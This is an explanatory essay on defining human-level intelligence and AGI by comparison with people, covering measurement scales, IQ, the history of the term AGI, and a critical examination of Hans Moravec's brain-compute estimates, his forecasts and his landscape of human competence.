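# Defining human-level and general machine intelligence by comparison with people: Moravec's human equivalence and its limits

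## Why machine intelligence is compared with people

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs as well as people on a stated range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad rather than narrow ability, and most people who define it compare it with what humans can do. Neither term has an agreed definition. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a third term, human equivalence, for a machine that matches a person, first in computing power and finally in everything a person can do.

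These definitions all compare machines with people because intelligence, unlike computing power, has no unit. Moravec could estimate how much computing power would equal a brain, but nobody can state how much intelligence a machine has. Researchers instead state which people it can match and at which tasks.

### Units and scales

A unit is a fixed amount of a quantity, used to measure other amounts of it. Ten one-kilogram weights balance a ten-kilogram sack, whoever does the weighing. Many useful numbers have no such unit. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and its members never agreed. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought they were really arguing about what the word "measurement" meant. He proposed classifying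 scales according to how far the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

On an ordinal scale, or ranking, the numbers give only an order. The classic example is mineral hardness, where a harder mineral scratches a softer one. The usual scale numbers ten reference minerals from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, but it would work just as well if they were numbered 1, 5, 6, 40 and so on, as long as the order stayed the same.

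On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and the formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts one into the other. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and both steps are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. The conversion does not preserve ratios. 20 is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. An interval scale allows any change of the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive. Adding a nonzero b changes the ratios, so they depend on where the makers of the scale chose to put zero.

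A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only change it allows is a change of unit, x′ = ax. Mass has a ratio scale, so a ten-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram one whether the unit is kilograms, pounds or grams. Temperature also has one, the absolute scale, on which 20 °C is about 293 kelvins and 10 °C is about 283. On that scale, 20 °C is about 3.5 percent hotter than 10 °C.

Statisticians have disputed this scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object in particular to using it to decide which statistics a computer package should offer. The argument here needs only the arithmetical fact that some comparisons depend on an arbitrary choice of zero and others do not.

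### What an IQ score is

People have tested human intelligence for over a century without producing a unit for it. To produce a modern IQ score, testers compare a person's raw result with those of a large sample of people of about the same age. They then place it on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean, of 15. The formula is IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations the person is above or below the average. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

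The IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions, so the ratio between two scores does not show how many times more intelligent one person is than another. Someone who scores 150 may appear twice as intelligent as someone who scores 75. If the testers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same answers would give scores of about 833 and 333, a ratio of 2.5. With a mean of zero, the ratio would be minus two.

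The psychologist Richard Haier made the same complaint about his own field, where researchers had reported that memory training raises intelligence. Haier (2014) wrote in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that IQ points are unlike inches, litres or grams, and that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30 percent smarter than a person with an IQ of 100. A score of 130 is in the top 2 percent of the population and a score of 100 is in the middle, and a score means little unless it is compared with other people's.

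Specialists disagree about whether IQ scores do more than rank people. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. Haier calls them interval scales but says they only estimate rank order, and adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, regard the scores as ordinal at best. The disagreement matters for averaging scores or comparing gains. But none of these specialists believes that IQ is a ratio scale, so none of their views supports using IQ scores to call one person "twice as intelligent" as another.

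IQ was originally a quotient: early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who passed the tasks that ten-year-olds usually pass scored 125. Mental age is expressed in years, but it depends on a comparison with other children. The comparison group also changes. Raw scores in many countries rose by roughly three points a decade over the twentieth century, and testers have to renew their samples, so the same answers earn a lower IQ when compared with a later generation.

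Some psychologists have looked for a real unit of intelligence. Arthur Jensen wanted to replace test scores with response times in milliseconds, which form a ratio scale. Haier thought the idea promising but wrote in 2014 that no ratio scale of intelligence existed yet. The proposal looks worse for machines, because computers have always been fast.

### McCarthy's answer

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. This definition does not mention people, but McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on relating it to human intelligence.

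His reason was that nobody could say in general which kinds of computational procedure should be called intelligent. Researchers understood only some of the mechanisms of intelligence. A general definition would also have to cover the rest, which they could identify only by pointing to the creatures that had them. The history of temperature is somewhat similar, in that people built working thermometers long before they had a theory of heat with an absolute zero.

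McCarthy also concluded that intelligence is not a single thing that a machine either has or lacks, so a program that performs well using a few well-understood mechanisms counts as "somewhat intelligent". He further concluded that a machine has no mental age, because machines do not acquire abilities in the order that children do. Programs of the time had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers but lacked some that two-year-olds have.

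He saw little use in giving computers IQ tests, because these tests sample a few abilities and rely on the way abilities go together in people. For example, testers ask children to repeat a long string of digits because those who can do it tend to do well at other mental work. Even a very limited computer can repeat digits easily, so its success reveals nothing about its other abilities. An IQ score loses its meaning when abilities don't go together as they do in people. Researchers now call this condition jaggedness, or an uneven profile, meaning that a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

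No unit of intelligence has won general acceptance since 2007. Mathematical definitions of intelligence that leave people out do exist, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers them fairly remote from real systems. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he mentions a paper that collects more than seventy definitions of intelligence and grants that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what the word means. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) proposes ratio scales with an absolute zero, but they measure the demands that tasks make on a system, which is not quite the same as measuring an amount of intelligence.

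Researchers therefore compare machines with a reference, much as a mineralogist tests hardness by scratching a sample with a known mineral. People are the obvious reference because they are the only widely accepted example of broad intelligence. They are an awkward one, though, because they differ greatly among themselves and no single test settles the comparison.

### How the terms arose

Researchers compared machines with people before terms such as "human-level intelligence" were in use. Alan Turing's 1950 test judged a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes his forecast as an early attempt to define the goal. McCarthy said the field's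 ultimate aim was to make programs that solve problems and achieve goals as well as humans do, and he called this human-level intelligence.

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was worried about arms races between states with self-replicating factories, and brought in AI as a technology that could run such factories without people. By advanced artificial general intelligence Mark Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. What mattered was whether they could replace one, in running a mine, say, or planning a battle. (When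 Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote this definition, the words "industrial or military" are missing, which makes it broader than Gubrud wrote it.)

Gubrud cited Moravec's forecast that computers would equal brains, cost for cost, within a few decades, and borrowed his phrase "human equivalence". But alongside the earliest definition of AGI, Gubrud expressed doubt that machines would ever simply equal people. He wrote that AI would more likely develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". Even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, he argued, because it would not tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

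Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a better title than "Real AI", their working title. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, but Goertzel remembers it as around 2002. The editors rejected "strong AI" because it implicitly belittled existing programs and already had another meaning in philosophy. They liked that Legg's term echoed the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

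The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, describes systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve new ones. It does not compare these systems with people, so it separates generality from human-level ability, which later usage conflates. Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

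He is probably right, but a definition without such a point has no threshold, and it leaves open how many problems make a variety. Goertzel himself concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. Some researchers hold that the early language models already qualified, and the book's wording makes it hard to prove them wrong. Definitions keep returning to human ability, seemingly less because of any theory of intelligence than because it provides both an example of breadth and a level to reach.

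### Current definitions side by side

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner collected several definitions in a 2026 essay, including two different ones from OpenAI. The table shows four from her collection alongside the definition in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

| Source of the definition | People | Tasks | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|---|
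| OpenAI's charter | "humans", not specified | economically valuable work | outperform people at most of it |
| Google DeepMind | "humans", not specified | cognitive tasks | be at least as capable at most of them |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "humans", not specified | cognitive capabilities | exhibit all of them |
| METR | experts | non-physical work, including projects lasting months | automate the vast majority of it |
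| François Chollet, AI researcher | none named | new skills outside the training data | acquire them efficiently |

A program that does most desk work about as well as an ordinary employee, but cannot learn an unfamiliar skill on the job, arguably satisfies Google DeepMind's definition. It fails OpenAI's, which requires outperforming people, and METR's, which uses experts as the standard. It also fails Hassabis's, which requires all cognitive capabilities, including learning, and fails Chollet's outright. Chollet's definition does not mention people, but "efficiently" needs a standard, and the most convenient one is how quickly a person learns.

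Toner argues that such differences once did little harm. Had machines improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because their abilities are uneven, they can meet different definitions years apart. She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. She proposes retiring the term and naming specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research. That would help, but another milestone on her list, AI "as adaptable as humans", still requires a comparison with people.

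### Five choices

A firm that wants to know whether a program has reached human level at office work must first decide which people to compare it with: the average adult, its own clerks or the best clerk it ever employed. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, a far lower standard than METR's experts. The firm must also decide which tasks count. Letter writing and bookkeeping are easy to test, but calming an angry customer is harder, and many definitions leave out physical work such as carrying the post upstairs.

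Anyone comparing a program with people must also decide how to score the performance. They could count errors, time the work or, if the task is writing a letter, ask judges which one they prefer, and they could allow the program one attempt or ten. They must also decide whether it matters how the program does the task. McCarthy held that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that the task requires. Burnell and colleagues deliberately look only at what a system accomplishes.

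The fourth choice is how to combine the scores. Suppose the program does better than 99 percent of clerks at arithmetic and better than 10 percent at planning a week's work. Its average is 54.5, just above the middle of the staff, but it would fail if it had to reach the middle on every task. The average may also be inaccurate, because percentiles are ranks, and Stevens warned that a mean of ranks is wrong to the extent that the steps between them are unequal.

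Finally, the firm must choose a threshold. It may ask the program to equal people or to beat them, on most tasks or on all, at the median or near the top. Burnell and colleagues describe one system that exceeds the median person on every faculty they list and another that reaches the 99th percentile on every one. A firm could reasonably call either human-level, but a program that meets the first standard can fail the second with the same results.

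## Moravec's estimate of the computing power that equals a brain

Moravec began by comparing computing power, which seems to avoid all five choices. Computing power has units, so he could estimate how much a brain has, measure how much a machine has, and divide one by the other. He estimated the brain's computing power by several methods between 1974 and 1998, and his results ranged from about one trillion to about 100 trillion operations per second.

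In the mid-1970s, Moravec was a student at Stanford, writing a program to steer a vehicle by television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture on a PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research. Moravec thought human-level intelligence needed a much faster computer. His adviser, McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy joking that human-level intelligence needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

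### A million PDP-10s

Moravec began his estimate with the human eye in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points. He assumed that the brain processes this picture in successive layers, each applying one simple operation, such as picking out edges, to every point. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as one layer, so each picture goes through a thousand operations. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations per second.

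A carefully written PDP-10 program took 160 seconds to perform one of these operations, or 1/160 of an operation per second. Dividing the visual system's 10,000 operations per second by this rate gives a ratio of 1.6 million. Moravec then reduced the ratio by a factor of about ten, reasoning that a program could skip operations it did not need, and estimated that the visual system was equal to roughly 100,000 PDP-10s.

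In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy pointed out an awkward consequence of an earlier draft of Moravec's essay. If a picture needs a thousand operations and the machine takes 160 seconds over each, it should finish the picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed were missing, he should have been able to show a machine that saw as well as a person, but very slowly. Moravec's essay contains a partial answer, which is that slow machines make experiments slow, so programmers cannot try many ideas. That helps explain why nobody had written the program, but it means that the program was missing as well as the speed.

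### Compute power in bits per second

For his second route Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to any system, whatever its parts, and he took one from information theory. Suppose a machine can move from its present state to any of N next states, all equally likely. The move then carries log₂ N bits of information: one bit for two possibilities, two bits for four, ten bits for 1,024. Dividing by the time t that the move takes gives what he called compute power:

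CP = log₂ N / t

The PDP-10 executed about one instruction per microsecond. Each instruction combined one of 2⁵ operations with one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, so there were 2²⁷ possible instructions and the compute power was 27 million bits per second. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the more technical version of the essay, Moravec (1976) explains that this figure is too high because instructions can often be reordered without changing the result. He assumed for simplicity that order never matters. The million instructions executed in a second can be ordered in 1,000,000! (a million factorial) ways, and log₂ of that number is about 18.5 million. Subtracting this from 27 million leaves 8.5 million bits per second.

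Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. The number of possible states, N, is then 2 to the power of 40 billion, and the compute power is 40 × 10⁹ bits divided by 10⁻³ seconds, or 40 × 10¹² bits per second. He called this about a million times the power of the PDP-10, but the division gives 4.7 million, or 1.5 million with the uncorrected PDP-10 figure of 27 million bits per second.

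N depends on who is watching, which is a problem for this measure. Moravec acknowledged this, writing that the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder". His example was a display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4 at fixed intervals. For an adult who knows what comes next, N is 1, log₂ 1 is 0, and the display has no compute power. A young child who can't predict the next number could reasonably think that the display is computing something.

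Someone who knows the PDP-10's program and the contents of its memory can predict every step, so for that person its compute power is also zero. The figure of 8.5 million is its compute power for someone who doesn't know which program is running. The brain figure assumes an observer who knows even less, because it treats every pattern of firing as equally likely to follow every other. On that assumption, 40 billion coins, all tossed a thousand times a second, have the same compute power as a brain.

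Moravec also counted individual components in the brain but whole instructions in the computer, and he acknowledged that this accounted for much of the gap. A processor made of 100,000 devices, each able to switch in 100 nanoseconds, could reach 10¹² bits per second if engineers rewired it for every task. The brain would then be only 40 times as powerful. But one user of a shared PDP-10 running an interpreted language might get 10,000 bits per second, which would make the brain four billion times as powerful. The measure gives a definite ratio only after someone has decided which parts to count and what the observer knows.

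### From the retina to the brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec changed his method. He chose a part of the brain whose function was well understood, the retina, and estimated how much computing power it would take to do the same job. The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He gave the best-known version of the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

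Each of the million fibres that leave the retina reports on one small patch of the image, signalling differences in light across space or time. Moravec treated each report as the detection of an edge or a movement, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and the calculation runs as follows:

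1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the brain

The second line rests on his statement that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

Comparing the retina's output with a program's is a better method than counting possible states, because it doesn't depend on what an observer expects and doesn't count retinal activity that has no effect on the output. It also gave Moravec a good reply to an objection from Paul Hughes, who suggested in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, might take part in computation. If so, the estimate would be at least a hundred times too low. Moravec replied that he had started from the output of the whole retina, not from neurons, so the 1,000 MIPS already covered anything inside the cells that contributed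 to that output. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, added that there was no evidence that microtubules compute anything, and that all complex cells have them, including those of creatures without brains.

As Moravec conceded, the reply holds only if the retina does nothing beyond what researchers know about. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for the funder Open Philanthropy. He notes that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells need a great deal of computing, which may mean that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. He considers this weak evidence for a higher figure.

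The factor of 100,000 is harder to defend. Both in the article and in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), an extract from his book on robots, Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the 1,500 cubic centimetres he gives for the brain is 30,000 times that. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina would have to cover only 0.3 square centimetres.

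The human retina is much bigger than Moravec assumed. It covers roughly 11 square centimetres and averages about a quarter of a millimetre thick, for a volume of nearly 0.3 cubic centimetres. That makes the brain only about 5,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec could not have meant just the central part, because the million fibres in his calculation come from the whole retina.

| Basis of the ratio | Brain compared with retina | Estimate for the brain |
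|---|---|---|
| Moravec's stated ratio | 100,000 times | 100 million MIPS |
| Moravec's retinal dimensions | at least 30,000 times | at least 30 million MIPS |
| Actual size of the retina | about 5,000 times | about 5 million MIPS |
| Number of neurons | about 1,000 times | about 1 million MIPS |

The last row uses Moravec's own counts of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who later studied how to simulate brains, argued in the peer commentary that neuron counts were a better guide than volume because the two tissues differ in structure. He concluded that the estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, but his correction makes the brain a smaller multiple of the retina, which would mean the estimate is too large.

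Moravec preferred volume because evolution can produce two small neurons or one large one with the same resources, and a large neuron with thousands of connections may do the work of many small ones. The choice matters a great deal because the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but takes up only about 10 percent of its volume, according to Carlsmith. Moravec admitted that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his estimate could be too high or too low.

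### Memory and Deep Blue as checks

Moravec checked the figure of 100 million MIPS in two ways. He first compared the brain's memory with its speed. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and the brain appeared to have the same ratio.

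That agreement is weak evidence. One byte was a guess, although Sandberg thought that experience with models supported it. Moravec explained that the ratio in computers reflects what their buyers find convenient, because a machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its memory. Security cameras and flight controllers have very different ratios, so a brain could too. A brain with only 5 million MIPS would take 20 seconds to run through its memory, and the argument does not rule that out.

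The second check used the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second with special chips. A chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed, or 1/30 of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the result as support for the estimate.

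This argument is close to circular, because Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate of the brain's power that he was checking. Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Moravec had put the brain at 10 million MIPS, the efficiency would have been about 1/3, and at a billion MIPS, about 1/300. Either might seem plausible for a brain that did not evolve to play chess.

The check sets a lower limit on the brain's computing power, since Kasparov could not use more than his whole brain. The limit is the computing power that chess at his level requires, which is far less than 3 million MIPS. If it were 3 million, the estimate of 1 million from neuron numbers would be too low. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would match Kasparov on a 486 personal computer from 1994. That computer's chip runs at 100 megahertz and executes at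 most one instruction per tick, so it has no more than 100 MIPS. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives the program a rating of about 3,000 on an ordinary processor of 1997, when Kasparov's rating was a little over 2,800.

By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would then have been using about a millionth of his brain. It seems more likely that the 3 million MIPS reflected the programming methods of the time. The same could be true of the figure of 100 instructions per detection, on which the retinal estimate depends, since it also came from the programs researchers happened to have.

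### Power without programs

Even if the figure were correct, a computer that reached it would be fast enough but would still need a program. In his comments, McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power. He thought existing computers might reach it if someone programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

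Moravec argued for the importance of hardware mostly from the history of AI. In the 1998 article, he wrote that AI researchers worked with computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because their budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Progress was slow until the power available to them began doubling every year, and then programs started to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

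In the peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that these examples came from areas many AI researchers had avoided because they knew computing power was the obstacle there. Those researchers had chosen problems in which they thought the obstacle was knowledge, meaning the huge number of facts a program would need, and faster computers would not necessarily help with those. Duch made a related point about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised machines that made enormous numbers of logical inferences per second. He said not much had come of it.

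Hanson also asked why, if computing power determined the pace of progress, funders should not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the price of computing halves every year, and AI requires 100 million MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, so they succeed in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget could each afford a machine about a hundred times more powerful and would have enough power by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because discoveries take trial and error and some luck.

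This is a large concession, because it makes the number of attempts matter as well as the speed of the machines. Hanson replied that a proper model must include the number and cost of the attempts. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people at once.

Modern AI developers create much of their software by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec partly anticipated this, since he expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside them. In four months, such a computer does about ten billion times as much work as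 the robot's own computer does in a second, which would have been enough to cover the ratio in Carlsmith's example. But Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS refers only to the finished robot.

### An equivalence that runs one way

In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec rates people, animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate their behaviour. This equivalence works in only one direction. A computer of 100 million MIPS could imitate a person if it had the right program, but no person could imitate the computer. Moravec puts human ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second.

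The same brain therefore has two ratings that differ by a factor of at least 100 trillion, one for everything it does and one for working through a computer program by hand. Deep Blue also has two ratings, 3 million MIPS at chess and about a thousand MIPS at anything else. A single figure for a brain's computing power does not show which tasks a machine of the same power will do well. Moravec used a separate picture, his landscape of human competence, to compare people and machines task by task.

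### Later estimates

Later researchers mostly measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Floating-point operations are basic arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts. MIPS don't convert neatly into FLOP/s, but Katja Grace (2015) translated Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a formula that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had fitted to real computers.

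Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. The range comes mainly from counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. A program might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does.

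Moravec's converted figure falls near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. This is mild support at best for his estimate, because the range spans a factor of 10,000. The same formula converts the figure of 5 million MIPS to about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the range.

Other estimates are much further apart. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports published figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain in detail would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of firing neurons and 10²⁵ if the simulation included the brain's chemistry. The engineer Eric Drexler, like Moravec, compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that the brain's basic capacity was below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

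Counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power, as Carlsmith shows with the V100 computer chip. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so that estimate is 200,000 times too high. The gap is similar for Moravec's PDP-10, where counting devices gave 10¹² bits per second, more than 100,000 times the 8.5 million from counting instructions. Nobody knows whether the same is true of brains. If it is, the 1976 figure for the brain, which came from counting neurons, could be far too high.

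### The dates

Moravec made a forecast with each estimate. The table combines his recollections in *Robot Predictions Evolution* with the dates in his essays and a later forecast that Grace quotes.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| 1976 | about 10¹² | a $1 million computer | about 1986 |
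| late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer | about 2000 |
| mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | the 2020s |
| 2009 | 10¹⁴ | a home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's early forecasts were wrong even about hardware. In 1976 he estimated that $1,000 would buy a small computer slightly less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, although his own chart showed them falling a hundredfold per decade. His starting price was also too low. According to his 1998 article, a PDP-10 provided just under 1 MIPS, and the price of 1 MIPS did not fall to $1,000 until 1990.

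The 1998 forecast was much more accurate. Carlsmith reports that in 2020 a V100 chip provided about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. The GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and also provides about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, somewhat more than Moravec's figure as Grace converts it. AI systems became broadly capable in the same decade, although the strongest run in data centres and not on home computers. Many of Moravec's colleagues had thought a timescale of a few centuries more believable.

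Memory has not kept up with computing speed. The graphics card has 32 gigabytes, while Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100,000. Even at two dollars a gigabyte, a low price for fast memory, that would cost $200,000. The cheapest fast hardware no longer follows his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, so whether human-equivalent hardware has become cheap depends on whether it must include that much memory.

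Grace questioned the $1,000 price. A computer that cost $1,000 and worked 40 hours a week for three years would cost about 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than a person could earn doing the same job. An employer should be willing to pay about a million dollars for such a computer, so by that reasoning the hardware became worth buying more than a decade before Moravec's date. In 2015 Grace calculated that 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started. It had not, so either matching the brain takes more than 100 million MIPS or McCarthy was right in 1976 that researchers also lacked the program.

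## Moravec's landscape: matching people task by task

A computer with the power of a brain still needs a program, so Moravec also defined human equivalence by behaviour, as the ability to do everything a person can do. In his 1998 article, he illustrated the idea with a "landscape of human competence" that a flood slowly covers.

In Moravec's landscape, the lowlands are arithmetic and rote memorisation, the foothills are theorem proving and chess, and the peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The rising water is the performance of computers. It began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048.

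Moravec pictured machine ability as level water because computers are universal machines. Any computer can do what another does if it has the right program and enough speed and memory, so he thought their potential was the same across all tasks. Human ability is strong in whatever mattered for survival and weak elsewhere, so nearly everyone can walk and hold a conversation but few people can prove theorems.

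### Moravec's paradox

The landscape grew out of an observation Moravec had published ten years earlier in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, although Minsky and the roboticist Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the 1980s. In the same book, Moravec predicted human equivalence within forty years.

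In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Two computers at his university, Carnegie Mellon, played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but the best robotic machine for finding and moving the pieces was complex and unreliable.

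Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved well were more likely to survive, so large parts of the brain became efficient at seeing and moving. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People overlook their skill at seeing because everyone has it, and admire rarer skills such as chess.

Arithmetic is the extreme case, where early computers looked powerful because people are so poor at the task. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that a person calculating uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times more than the early computers.

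This explains well why people misjudge which tasks are hard. But it predicts which skills machines will acquire last only if engineers have to reproduce what evolution built, and sometimes they can find another way.

### Dominance

Moravec gave a plain version of his behavioural standard in a 1995 interview with Wired magazine, which Elon University records among other predictions. By 2040, he said, "there will be no job people can do better than robots". To state this more exactly, let T be a set of tasks, m(t) the machine's score on task t and h(t) the human score, with higher scores being better. The machine is human-equivalent over T if

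m(t) ≥ h(t) for every t in T

The usual name for this relation is dominance. The invented scores below show how it works for two machines and three tasks.

| | Sums per minute | Chess rating | Shirts folded per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 1,500 | 40 |
| Machine A | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | 5 |
| Machine B | 10,000 | 1,600 | 45 |

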